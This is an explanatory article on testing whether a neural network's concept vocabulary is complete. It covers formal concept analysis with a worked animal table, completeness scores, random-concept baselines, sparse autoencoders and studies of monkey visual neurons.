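# Testing whether a model's extracted concept set is complete and closed

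## Concept explanations and the mathematics of closed sets

A concept explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of named properties of its inputs, such as "striped" or "lays eggs". The network works with activations, long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, and hardly anyone can read these directly. Each named property is a concept, and the full list of concepts used to explain a network is the concept vocabulary. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is partly present.

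An older way to explain an image classifier is to shade the pixels that mattered most to its answer. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews an experiment that compared this method with concept scores. The experimenters took photographs with a caption at the bottom, such as a cab with the word "cab", and varied the noise in both so that some classifiers relied on the caption and others on the object. Fifty people then had to work out which of the two each classifier relied on. With pixel shadings, 52% got it right, which is about chance, while with concept scores nearly everyone did.

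That is a large gap, but the experimenters had built the classifiers and so knew which concepts to put in the vocabulary. Someone explaining a network from the outside can't be sure of choosing the right ones. The vocabulary may lack a property the network uses, include distinctions the network does not make, or depend on rules that seem to hold only because nobody has thought of a counterexample. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, studies tables of objects and their properties, and it turns some of these concerns into questions with exact answers.

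### How a network gets a vocabulary

A probe starts with a trained network and a concept chosen in advance. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one as having the concept or not, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum plus a constant, that predicts the label from the activations. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the concept activation vector. One well-known method, TCAV, shifts the activations slightly in that direction and measures the share of a class's training examples whose score for the class goes up. A concept counts as related to the class if this share differs significantly from the share for random concepts.

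A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network makes no use of it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden quantities through a fixed random transformation into a small network, then used a linear probe to recover them. With about 100 features, the probe did as well on an untrained network with random weights as on a trained one. The networks differed when the researchers instead predicted the features from the quantities. At a width of 1,024, the quantities accounted for 99% of the variance in a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but only about 20% in the random one.

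Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues cite work on single neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. So even a neuron that detects a concept well may have little effect on the model's predictions.

A concept bottleneck model has a built-in vocabulary of named concepts. It predicts a score for each concept, then computes its output from those scores alone. Training requires examples labeled with both the correct answer and the concepts present. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) points out that such a model is a standalone predictor, not a tool for studying another network. Kůr and colleagues distinguish models that pass probabilities to the output stage from those that pass unbounded logits. In both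 versions, a score can take many values even though the concept is either present or absent. The score can therefore carry information beyond whether the concept is present, a problem called concept leakage.

According to *Concepts from Representations* (2026), most designers of concept bottlenecks write the concepts by hand or have a language model generate them, typically without regard to the training data or the image encoder. Such a list can miss variation in the data or include distinctions that the encoder can barely make. The paper proposes finding the units first and naming them afterwards.

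Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features a network represents. They turned to SAEs because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it may be why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that takes an activation vector h from the first, computes a much longer vector z = σ(Uh + b) with few active entries, and reconstructs h as ĥ = Dz + c. The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c so that ĥ comes close to h while z stays sparse. Each entry of z is a unit, and the matching column of D is the direction that unit contributes to ĥ. These dictionaries of units get large, and Shi and colleagues mention one with 16 million units for GPT-4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies SAEs to the language model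 Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the excitement about the method to two papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham and colleagues. Both extracted interpretable features from transformers, the type of network behind language models.

In the last step, a person or a language model names each unit by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, conclude from this practice that a set of examples, rather than a direction in space, determines a unit's meaning. It is unclear how far to trust the names. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE units did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks. Shi and colleagues also describe SAEs whose directions barely moved from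 their random starting points but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Each method produces a grid with inputs as rows, concepts or units as columns, and a score in each cell. Applying a threshold converts the scores to yes-or-no values.

### Six animals and five concepts

Formal concept analysis begins with such a table, called a formal context. It has a set of rows, a set of columns, and a cross wherever the row has the column's property. In the founding paper of 1982, reprinted as Wille (2009), *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, Wille complained that lattice theory had grown rich in results while its connections to its surroundings weakened. He proposed to interpret the theory as concretely as possible, which is why the method uses tables. Wille (2005), *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, tabulates 22 words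 for bodies of water, from "tarn" to "sea", against eight properties such as "running" and "maritime". A table of six animals is enough to show the main ideas.

| | feathers | fur | flies | aquatic | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | | × | | × |
| duck | × | | × | × | × |
| penguin | × | | | × | × |
| bat | | × | × | | |
| otter | | × | | × | |
| platypus | | × | | × | × |

(Wille's word for a column is "attribute", and "formal concept" is his term for something else, the nodes that come up below. In interpretability the columns, "feathers" and "fur", are the concepts.)

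Closed sets are defined using two operations, called the derivation operators. For a set A of rows, A′ is the set of columns that every row in A has. For a set B of columns, B′ is the set of rows that have every column in B. For example, {duck, platypus}′ = {aquatic, eggs}, since those are the two properties that ducks and platypuses share, and {aquatic, eggs}′ = {duck, penguin, platypus}. Every row has all the columns in an empty set, so the empty set of columns gives all six animals. By the same reasoning, the empty set of rows gives all five columns. Adding rows to A either shrinks A′ or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of adding columns to B.

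The closure of a set is the result of applying both operations in turn. For a set of columns B, the closure, written B″, is the set of all columns shared by every row that has all the columns in B. For example, if B = {flies, eggs}, B″ contains every column shared by all rows that have both flies and eggs.

1. Find the rows with both. Eagle and duck qualify. The bat flies but has no cross under "eggs".
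2. Find what those rows share. The eagle has feathers, flies and eggs; the duck has these and "aquatic" as well. They share feathers, flies and eggs.

The closure of {flies, eggs} is therefore {feathers, flies, eggs}, because every animal in this table that flies and lays eggs also has feathers. Taking the closure again adds nothing, since eagle and duck are still the only rows with all three attributes. A set is closed if it equals its closure, so {feathers, flies, eggs} is closed and {flies, eggs} is not. Sets of rows also have closures. Penguin and platypus share "aquatic" and "eggs", and duck is the only other row with both, so the closure of {penguin, platypus} is {duck, penguin, platypus}.

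Closure satisfies three laws, which Ignatov (2017) uses in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* to define a closure operator on any set.

- It is extensive: B ⊆ B″. The rows in B′ are there because they have everything in B, so B is certainly among the things they share.
- It is monotone: if B₁ ⊆ B₂, then B₁″ ⊆ B₂″. More columns mean fewer rows, and fewer rows have at least as much in common. {flies} is already closed, and its closure sits inside that of {flies, eggs}.
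- It is idempotent: closing a set twice gives the same result as closing it once. Every row in B′ has all of B″, by the definition of B″. Conversely, a row that has all of B″ has all of B, so it lies in B′. The rows behind B and the rows behind B″ are thus the same rows, and what they share is the same too.

A node is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so each side determines the other. The set of rows A is the node's extent, and the set of columns B is its intent. Ignatov traces the idea of treating a notion as such a pair to the *Logic of Port-Royal* (1662), which did not formalize it mathematically. *LCM from FCA Point of View* (2020) states that the closed sets of columns are exactly the intents of the nodes. A crude but reliable way to list all nodes is therefore to close every possible set of columns and remove the duplicates. The five columns have 32 possible sets, which reduce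 to 14 closed sets.

| Node | Extent (rows) | Intent (columns) | Single concept with this extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six animals | none | – |
| 2 | duck, penguin, otter, platypus | aquatic | aquatic |
| 3 | eagle, duck, penguin, platypus | eggs | eggs |
| 4 | eagle, duck, bat | flies | flies |
| 5 | bat, otter, platypus | fur | fur |
| 6 | eagle, duck, penguin | feathers, eggs | feathers |
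| 7 | duck, penguin, platypus | aquatic, eggs | – |
| 8 | eagle, duck | feathers, flies, eggs | – |
| 9 | duck, penguin | feathers, aquatic, eggs | – |
| 10 | otter, platypus | fur, aquatic | – |
| 11 | bat | fur, flies | – |
| 12 | platypus | fur, aquatic, eggs | – |
| 13 | duck | feathers, flies, aquatic, eggs | – |
| 14 | none | all five | – |

Five of the 14 nodes have a name in the vocabulary, meaning a single concept that applies to exactly the animals in the node. Node 7, which contains the duck, the penguin and the platypus, has no such name. These are the aquatic egg-layers, but "aquatic" alone also covers the otter, and "eggs" alone also covers the eagle. If a network had a unit that fired on just these three animals, a researcher looking for the best single concept would pick one of those two and be wrong about one animal. The error would come from matching units to single concepts,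 since "aquatic" and "eggs" together fit the unit exactly.

The nodes, ordered by inclusion of their extents, form the concept lattice. Node 9 (duck, penguin) lies below node 7 (duck, penguin, platypus), which lies below node 2. The order on the intents runs the other way, since a smaller group of animals shares more properties. In a lattice, any two nodes have a largest node below both and a smallest node above both, and we can find these using closure. To find the node below "flies" and "eggs", we intersect their extents, which gives eagle and duck, and combine their intents. The set {flies, eggs} is not closed, and its closure adds feathers, which gives node 8. To find the node above bat and platypus (nodes 11 and 12), we intersect their intents, which leaves fur, and combine their extents. The set {bat, platypus} is not closed either, and its closure adds the otter, which gives node 5.

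Wille's Basic Theorem states that the nodes of every table form a complete lattice, in which any collection of nodes, not just a pair, has such bounds. It also states the converse, that every complete lattice is the lattice of some table, up to relabeling. A researcher who builds a table from a network's activations therefore learns nothing from the mere fact that its nodes form a lattice, since a table filled in by coin tosses would also give one. Any information is in which nodes appear and how they are ordered. In the worst case, which Ignatov gives, the number of nodes is 2 to the power of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. That is 32 for the animals, but more than one billion for 30 concepts and at least 30 inputs.

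### What a vocabulary can fail at

The same warning applies to closure. Ignatov's tutorial includes the proposition that a table's nodes are exactly the pairs of the form (X″, X′), where X is any set of rows. A researcher who draws up a table of concepts, computes its lattice and checks whether every node is closed will therefore always find that it is, however bad the vocabulary. Finding faults in the vocabulary requires comparing it with something outside the table, such as the network's outputs, the network's internal units, or the cases that the table leaves out.

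The comparison with outputs tests predictive completeness, which is whether the concepts suffice to recover what the network outputs. If the vocabulary lacked "flies", duck and penguin would have identical rows (feathers, aquatic, eggs), and any function of the concept scores would give both the same answer. If the network treats ducks and penguins differently, the four remaining concepts cannot account for it. TCAV would not expose the gap, since it scores the listed concepts one at a time. All four might be related to the output while the one that makes the difference is missing. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe a separate completeness score, based on how well the best possible predictor does using only the concept scores.

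Closure tests whether the network's own units can pick out each concept exactly. Zhang and colleagues use a table with inputs as rows and SAE units as columns, while people supply the concepts as sets of inputs. The test is to find every unit that fires on all of a concept's inputs, and then every input on which those units fire together. If at least one unit fires on all the concept's inputs and the final set is the same as the original, some combination of units matches the concept exactly. If the final set is larger, no combination does.

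If the five columns of the animal table were units in a network, "bird" would pass the closure test, because eagle, duck and penguin share feathers and eggs and no other animal has both. "Flightless" would fail, because penguin, otter and platypus share only "aquatic", and the duck is aquatic too. Yet a linear probe could identify the flightless animals perfectly from the same five units by giving "flies" a negative weight. These results are consistent because closure uses only the units that are on, while a probe can also use the fact that a unit is off. A probe on the same yes-or-no columns can read any concept that passes, by counting how many of the shared units are on. It can also read some concepts that fail, so failing the test does not mean that the network lacks the information.

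The remaining comparison, completeness of rules, is with cases outside the table. It tests whether the known examples and the accepted rules together settle every implication. An implication is a rule that every row with certain columns also has certain others, and closures produce these rules directly. "Whatever flies and lays eggs has feathers" holds in the table because the closure of {flies, eggs} contains feathers, and "whatever has feathers lays eggs" holds because the closure of {feathers} contains eggs. Both rules hold in the table, but only the second holds outside it, because all birds lay eggs, while a butterfly flies and lays eggs but has no feathers.

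Only somebody who knows more animals can see that. Attribute exploration is a procedure for drawing on such knowledge. As *Constructing a Knowledge Base for Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2008) outlines it, an expert considers implications that hold in the table and either confirms each one or adds a new row that breaks it. The expert can skip many implications because they follow from others. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) defines an implication as following from a set of others if every set of columns that obeys those others obeys it too, so a short basis of implications can stand in for all the valid ones. The rules are complete when every possible implication either follows from the accepted ones or has a counterexample among the rows. The six animals do not meet that standard. Adding a row for the butterfly, with crosses under "flies" and "eggs" only, breaks the rule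 about feathers, makes {flies, eggs} a closed set, and brings the lattice to 15 nodes.

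## Predictive completeness: can the outputs be recovered from the concepts?

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2019) introduced the completeness score, which measures how well concept scores alone predict a network's output.

This notion of completeness is based on the statistical idea of a sufficient summary. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of heads and tails adds no information about the bias. Similarly, a concept set is complete if, once the concept scores are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the network's output.

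### The completeness score

Pick a layer and split the network there. The first part, φ, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, h, turns activations into a probability for each class. The completeness score of a set of concepts is

η = (A_C − a) / (A_f − a)

Here A_f is the network's own accuracy on a validation set, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_C is the best accuracy that the concept scores alone allow:

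A_C = sup_g P[ y = argmax_k h_k(g(v(x))) ]

- v(x) is the list of concept scores. Each concept is a direction in activation space, and its score measures how far φ(x) points that way. Scores below a threshold become zero. For an image, there is one list per patch.
- g is a function that turns the concept scores back into activations, so that h can process them as usual.
- h_k is the probability of class k, and argmax_k picks the most probable class.
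- y is the correct label, and P is the share of inputs for which the picked class equals y.
- sup_g means that g should be the best function for the job. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as g and leave h unchanged.

A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they do as well as the network.

Yeh and colleagues took a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy and extracted four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Assuming that guessing gives 50% accuracy, the concept scores alone gave about 89%. Two of the concepts responded to complaints, and the other two mostly to praise. They then appended typical phrases for one concept at a time to the test reviews. Phrases such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103,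 while phrases for the most positive concept raised it to 0.678. These changes are good evidence that the network responds to the concepts. The completeness of 0.97 is less impressive, because the extraction method looks for concepts that make completeness high.

Suppose a network always correctly outputs whether each animal in the animal table is aquatic, but the concept vocabulary lacks "aquatic". Eagle and duck then have the same row (feathers, flies, eggs), but the network answers no for the eagle and yes for the duck, so any function of the concept scores gets one of them wrong. The other four rows all differ, so the best possible accuracy is 5/6. Always guessing "aquatic" gives a baseline accuracy of 4/6, so the completeness score is (5/6 − 4/6) / (1 − 4/6) = 0.5. With a coin toss as the baseline, the score would be 2/3, so one needs to know how "random guessing" was defined before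 comparing two scores.

The conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) also measures the gap, in bits. It is the amount of information the full input X gives about the output Y when the concept scores C are already known. It is zero exactly when C is sufficient, and near zero when the vocabulary is nearly complete. In the example, the concepts determine the output for four of the animals and leave two equally likely outputs for the other two. That is one bit of uncertainty for a third of the animals, or 1/3 bit on average, compared with 0.92 bits when no concepts are known. Some bottleneck models add a residual, an extra channel that carries information about the input without passing through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses I(Y; X | C), with the label as Y, as the upper limit on what such a residual can add.

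The original score oddly compares predictions with the correct labels rather than with the network's outputs. If the network and the predictor built on the concepts are each right 90% of the time, the score is 1, yet the two could disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's own prediction instead. In its example of a model that decides on loans, whether a borrower later repaid has no bearing on how the borrower's profession affected the decision.

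For a single yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no output f, both coded as +1 and −1, Feng and colleagues show that the best accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 · Σ_ℓ P(c = ℓ) · |E[f | c = ℓ]|

The sum has one term for the inputs with the concept and one for those without it, and the formula gives the accuracy of guessing the majority answer in each group. For example, the concept could be "flies" and the output "aquatic". Three of the six animals fly, and only one of those is aquatic, so their mean output is −1/3. The other three are all aquatic, so their mean is 1. The formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 · (1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 1) = 5/6, the same accuracy as all four concepts together. The score of 0.5 therefore comes entirely from the biologically false rule that any animal that does not fly is aquatic, and feathers, fur and eggs contribute nothing to the score.

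Scores can also stay flat as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose output depends on whether an odd or an even number of m concepts is present, where each concept is present independently with probability 1/2. Knowing all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so the score stays at 0 until the last concept raises it to 1. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues suggest labeling more concepts when the score is low, but in this example users would see no improvement until they added the last one.

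### High scores from meaningless concepts

With "aquatic" back in the table, all six rows are different, and the completeness score is 1 for any output because the function g can be a lookup table with one entry per row. Suppose the output is whether the animal's name begins with "p", which is true of the penguin and the platypus. None of the five concepts concerns spelling, but a lookup table gets every animal right. Although g's result must pass through h, g can supply an activation that produces the correct answer as long as h can produce both answers.

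The same freedom can hide a missing concept. If the vocabulary lacks "feathers" instead of "aquatic", the six rows remain distinct. A network that outputs whether an animal has feathers then gets a completeness of 1, because the feathered animals in this table are exactly the egg-layers without fur. Adding the butterfly reveals the missing concept, because the butterfly flies and lays eggs and so has the same row as the eagle. The best accuracy is now 6/7 and always guessing "no feathers" gets 4/7, so completeness drops to 2/3.

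The usual practice is to test g on inputs it did not see in training. This rules out pure memorization, since a lookup table has no entry for a new input, but it does not rule out meaningless concepts. Concept scores are usually graded rather than binary, and enough of them can preserve most of the information in the activations, whatever the concepts are called.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used random concepts in place of real ones for the task of telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. The experimenters drew random planes through the space of pixel values and derived concept labels from them. As they added more of these concepts, accuracy approached the 99% that a similar model reached from the pixels themselves. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three image datasets for bottlenecks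 added to an already trained network. Accuracy with random concepts approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using a vocabulary of random letter strings, and again using terms from Roman law. They explain that many recent bottlenecks multiply the activations by one matrix to get concept scores, then multiply those scores by a second matrix to get the classes. The two matrices are equivalent to a single one, which an ordinary classifier with no concepts could have learned. The random vocabulary also had 2,500 entries, more than the 2,048 activations in the network's last hidden layer, so it barely restricted the information reaching the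 classifier.

When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the calculation of concept scores, accuracy with random strings fell about 25 points below accuracy with relevant concepts. They also propose a check to run before training, which takes the 100 concepts that respond most strongly to each image and computes the entropy of their responses. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all respond equally. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of bird photographs, where human-annotated attributes averaged 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

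Concepts with meaningless names can also predict well because of how the images were labeled. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with a phrase such as "bird pizza" and had an image-labeling model annotate the images again. In one of the systems tested, each class has its own list of concepts, and the labeling model checks each image only for the concepts on the list for that image's class. A "bird pizza" label therefore reveals the class, and one or two such concepts were enough for correct predictions. Design changes may help with some of these problems. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that arranging concepts in a hierarchy, with separate concepts at each branching point, limited how much accuracy random concepts could add.

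A completeness score should be reported with the score of a random vocabulary of the same size, run through the same architecture. If the two scores are close, the concept names contributed very little.

### A bound from reconstruction error

Computing a completeness score involves a search for the best g, and a poor search makes the vocabulary look worse than it is. Kůr and colleagues (September 2026) found a guarantee that avoids the search. It applies to concepts that come with an encoder E, which turns activations into concept scores, and a decoder D, which turns the scores back into activations. Sparse autoencoders have both. The framework compares three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

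- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the activations φ(x) and their reconstruction D(E(φ(x))).
- The fidelity error, FE, is the distance between the network's output and the output it gives when h runs on the reconstruction.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the distance between the network's output and the best prediction that any function could make from the concept scores.

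The three errors satisfy MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE, provided they are all finite and refer to the same distribution of inputs. The left inequality holds because running h on the reconstruction is one way to predict the output from the concept scores, and the best way is at least as good. The right inequality follows from the framework's assumption that h has a finite Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a change of size d in the activations changes the output by at most L · d. Common types of layer satisfy this assumption. If the reconstruction is perfect, the concepts are complete even without it.

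These errors compare predictions with the network's actual outputs, which avoids the problem with correct labels. The upper bound is loose, though. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from each of five extraction methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of L · RE just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output, while L allows for the worst direction. The left inequality was much tighter, since training better predictors on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%.

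A small reconstruction error thus guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete, but a large error does not show that they are incomplete, because the lost information may not affect the output. The guarantee also does not require the concepts to be meaningful, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. If one rotated the activation vector at random and called each new coordinate a concept, the reconstruction would be exact and the concept set perfectly complete, but there would be no reason to expect any coordinate to mean anything. The bound does not apply directly to a list of hand-picked concepts with one probe each, because there is no decoder.

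### Tests with a missing concept

A researcher who knows what is missing can check whether a low score or other warning sign appears. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of artificial images for this purpose. The images show two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents, and a rule that the researchers control determines the type from the robot's body parts. One relevant part is the foot, which comes in five pointy shapes and five flat ones. Only six of these ten shapes appear in the training images.

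The researchers compared two vocabularies. One had the true concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. The other imitated what an annotator would list after looking at the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in those images. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of four foot shapes that were not in the training images. In the second vocabulary, all the foot concepts are false for these robots, so a pointy-footed robot and a flat-footed one can have identical rows, just as the eagle and the duck did.

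| Share of robots classified correctly, with every concept value corrected | Unseen foot shapes | Seen foot shapes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| Concepts listed from training images | 77% | 92% | 86% |

An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 88%. If random guessing gets 50%, the flawed vocabulary's completeness is (86 − 50) / (88 − 50), or about 0.95. This score is high even though the vocabulary cannot describe the feet of two robots in five. The 15-point gap between seen and unseen foot shapes is a much clearer sign of the flaw, but finding it requires knowing which groups to compare.

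Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three more flexible designs that pass on information beyond the listed concepts, a common response to missing concepts. None beat the ordinary network, even with every concept corrected. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A probe trained on these vectors for robots with unseen foot shapes distinguished pointy from flat with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on the seen shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen ones. Whether such a model counts as complete therefore depends on which robots the researcher uses to fit g.

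In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for a missing concept in the relations between the known ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But someone who descends below the surface gets closer to both. The missing concept, depth, disturbs the expected relation between the two known ones.

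To detect this, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of two known concepts, q₁ and q₂, with the direction d of each unit in a sparse autoencoder. Their similarity measure resembles the cosine of an angle but gives more weight to directions that change the output of a separately trained classifier, especially on inputs where the classifier is unsure. The three directions are frustrated if

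sign sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign( sim(q₁, d) · sim(q₂, d) )

Two known concepts, q₁ and q₂, may point in opposite directions even though both are similar to the same unit d. The frustration of the pair is the largest absolute value of sim(q₁, d) · sim(q₂, d) among the units that satisfy the condition, or zero if none do.

The researchers generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the missing concepts correlated with the known ones. Frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models, while ordinary classifiers did equally well whether the correlations clashed or agreed. They also derived a formula for the best accuracy that the known concepts allow in this setting:

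accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(S/N)

S is the strength of the task signal in the known concepts, including what can be inferred from them about the missing concepts through correlation. N is the strength of the signal that cannot be recovered from the known concepts, plus noise. If S and N are equal, accuracy is 75%. Frustration mainly reduces S, because the missing concepts then counteract the known ones. A missing concept that is independent of the known ones adds to N without counteracting them, so the frustration score could fail to detect it even if it greatly reduces accuracy.

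Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks: distinguishing gulls from terns, and spotting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment were the known concepts and intensity of sentiment was the missing one. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the third was missing from the vocabulary, while ordinary cosine similarity showed no difference. The evidence is weak, with ten runs per task and p = 0.0488, and the researchers knew in advance which concept they had left out. A frustrated pair is also at most a hint about where to look for a missing concept, because frustration doesn't imply a logical contradiction. Positive and negative sentiment can be negatively correlated with each other while both rise with intensity, as they do in the headlines.

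Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, go further and add concepts until the gap closes. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and build a bottleneck model alongside it from the units of a sparse autoencoder. Each round after the first has four steps:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the units chosen so far, and find the inputs with the largest errors.
2. On those inputs, find the image patches or words that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck.
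3. Make a shortlist of the units that are active there.
4. Add the unit whose activity best matches the remaining errors, and retrain the bottleneck.

On a simple ten-class image task, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. Across six image datasets, the method chose 145 units on average and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Even randomly chosen units came within 2.1 points, though this took 231 units, which fits the findings on random concepts. On a set of news articles, about 94 units gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier that used more than 31,000.

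A vocabulary like this is complete for only one task. An account of everything a network does has been much harder to get, and Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from that goal.

Stammer and colleagues point out that their method cannot find a concept that the sparse autoencoder lacks, and that it copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognizes a class by an accidental feature of the photographs, the bottleneck will acquire a concept for that feature. This is useful in an explanation, provided that someone notices what the concept is. A more serious limit is that the method learns only from disagreements on the inputs it has. In the robot benchmark, six concepts for six foot shapes are enough to describe every foot in the training images, so a bottleneck with those concepts would probably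 never disagree with its teacher about feet until a new shape appeared.

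## Turning activations and annotations into a yes-or-no table

A completeness score can work with graded concept scores, but closures, lattices and implications need a yes-or-no table. Its rows may be single inputs, such as photographs, or whole classes, such as "eagle", and its columns may come from a network or from human annotation. If the cells start as numbers, someone must decide how large a number has to be to count as a yes.

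### What one threshold can change

Suppose two units in a network have these activations on four photographs (the numbers are invented):

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| duck | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| penguin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| otter | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the threshold for unit A is 0.5, the duck and the penguin get a cross in unit A's column. The lattice then depends on the threshold for unit B.

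| Threshold for B | Rows with a cross for B | Extents of the nodes | Rule between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | duck, penguin, otter | all four; duck, penguin, otter; duck, penguin | A implies B |
| 0.7 | duck, otter | all four; duck, penguin; duck, otter; duck | none |
| 0.85 | duck | all four; duck, penguin; duck | B implies A |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes only the penguin's cross, and the lattice grows from three nodes to four because the duck gets its own node. Raising it again to 0.85 removes the otter's cross, and the node for duck and otter disappears. The rule between the two units has reversed, even though the activations haven't changed. A node or rule that appears at only one threshold may therefore come from the threshold rather than the network.

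In 1989, Bernhard Ganter and Rudolf Wille set out formal concept analysis's general theory of such conversions, called conceptual scaling. It starts with a table of values, and a scale defines which yes-or-no columns are marked yes for each value. The simplest scale uses one threshold per unit. A finer scale gives unit B three columns, "above 0.5", "above 0.7" and "above 0.85". Together with the column for A, these produce five nodes, whose extents include every extent in the table above. Adding columns never removes an extent, because every extent except the set of all rows is either the set of rows marked yes in one column or the overlap of several such sets.

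The finer scale enlarges the lattice and also adds rules such as "B above 0.85 implies B above 0.5", which hold for any network. Anyone extracting rules from such a table has to set these aside first.

A scale can also count a unit's inactivity as a property by including negated columns, which have a cross where the unit is at or below its threshold. With both thresholds at 0.5, adding "not A" and "not B" increases the lattice from three nodes to seven. One of the new nodes contains only the otter, the one animal with B but not A.

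*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) uses a less obvious scale and applies it to a small network's weights instead of its activations. The method rounds each weight to a whole number, writes that number in binary and gives each binary digit its own yes-or-no value. Each extra digit halves the maximum rounding error. But neighboring values can look very different in binary. For example, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so they share no crosses.

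### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers applied the method to real neurons before artificial ones. *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) built tables from recordings of 26 cells in a monkey's visual cortex, in an area with cells that respond to faces. The monkey saw 1,704 images of faces, bodies, animals, fruit, landscapes and drawings for 55 milliseconds each, without pauses. The experimenters tested each cell on 600 or 1,200 of these images, showing each image between one and 15 times. The rows of the tables are images and the columns are cells.

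With so little time per image, it is hard to tell which electrical spikes belong to which picture. Endres and Földiák therefore used a statistical model, rather than a hand-picked threshold, to divide each cell's spike counts into a low and a high range. The model averages over all possible thresholds and time windows, giving more weight to those that reveal more about which image the monkey was seeing. An image gets a cross for a cell if the cell's response to it has a probability above 0.5 of belonging to the high range. Endres and Földiák dropped cells whose responses might carry no information about the images, or whose timing was too uncertain. Not every cell was tested on every image, so they made two tables, one of 364 images and 13 cells and another of 600 images and 12 cells.

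In part of the first lattice, all the nodes were about faces. The upper nodes introduced human and cartoon faces and had three cells in their intents. Further down, most nodes introduced a single monkey face, and the lowest had seven cells. Endres and Földiák suggest that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it does humans or cartoons. The second lattice had some nodes for faces, others for roundish things, and a node below these for images that were both. In a companion paper, *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding*, Endres, Földiák and Priss found the same general pattern with 310 images and 16 cells. The specific faces in that study also included the monkey's caregivers.

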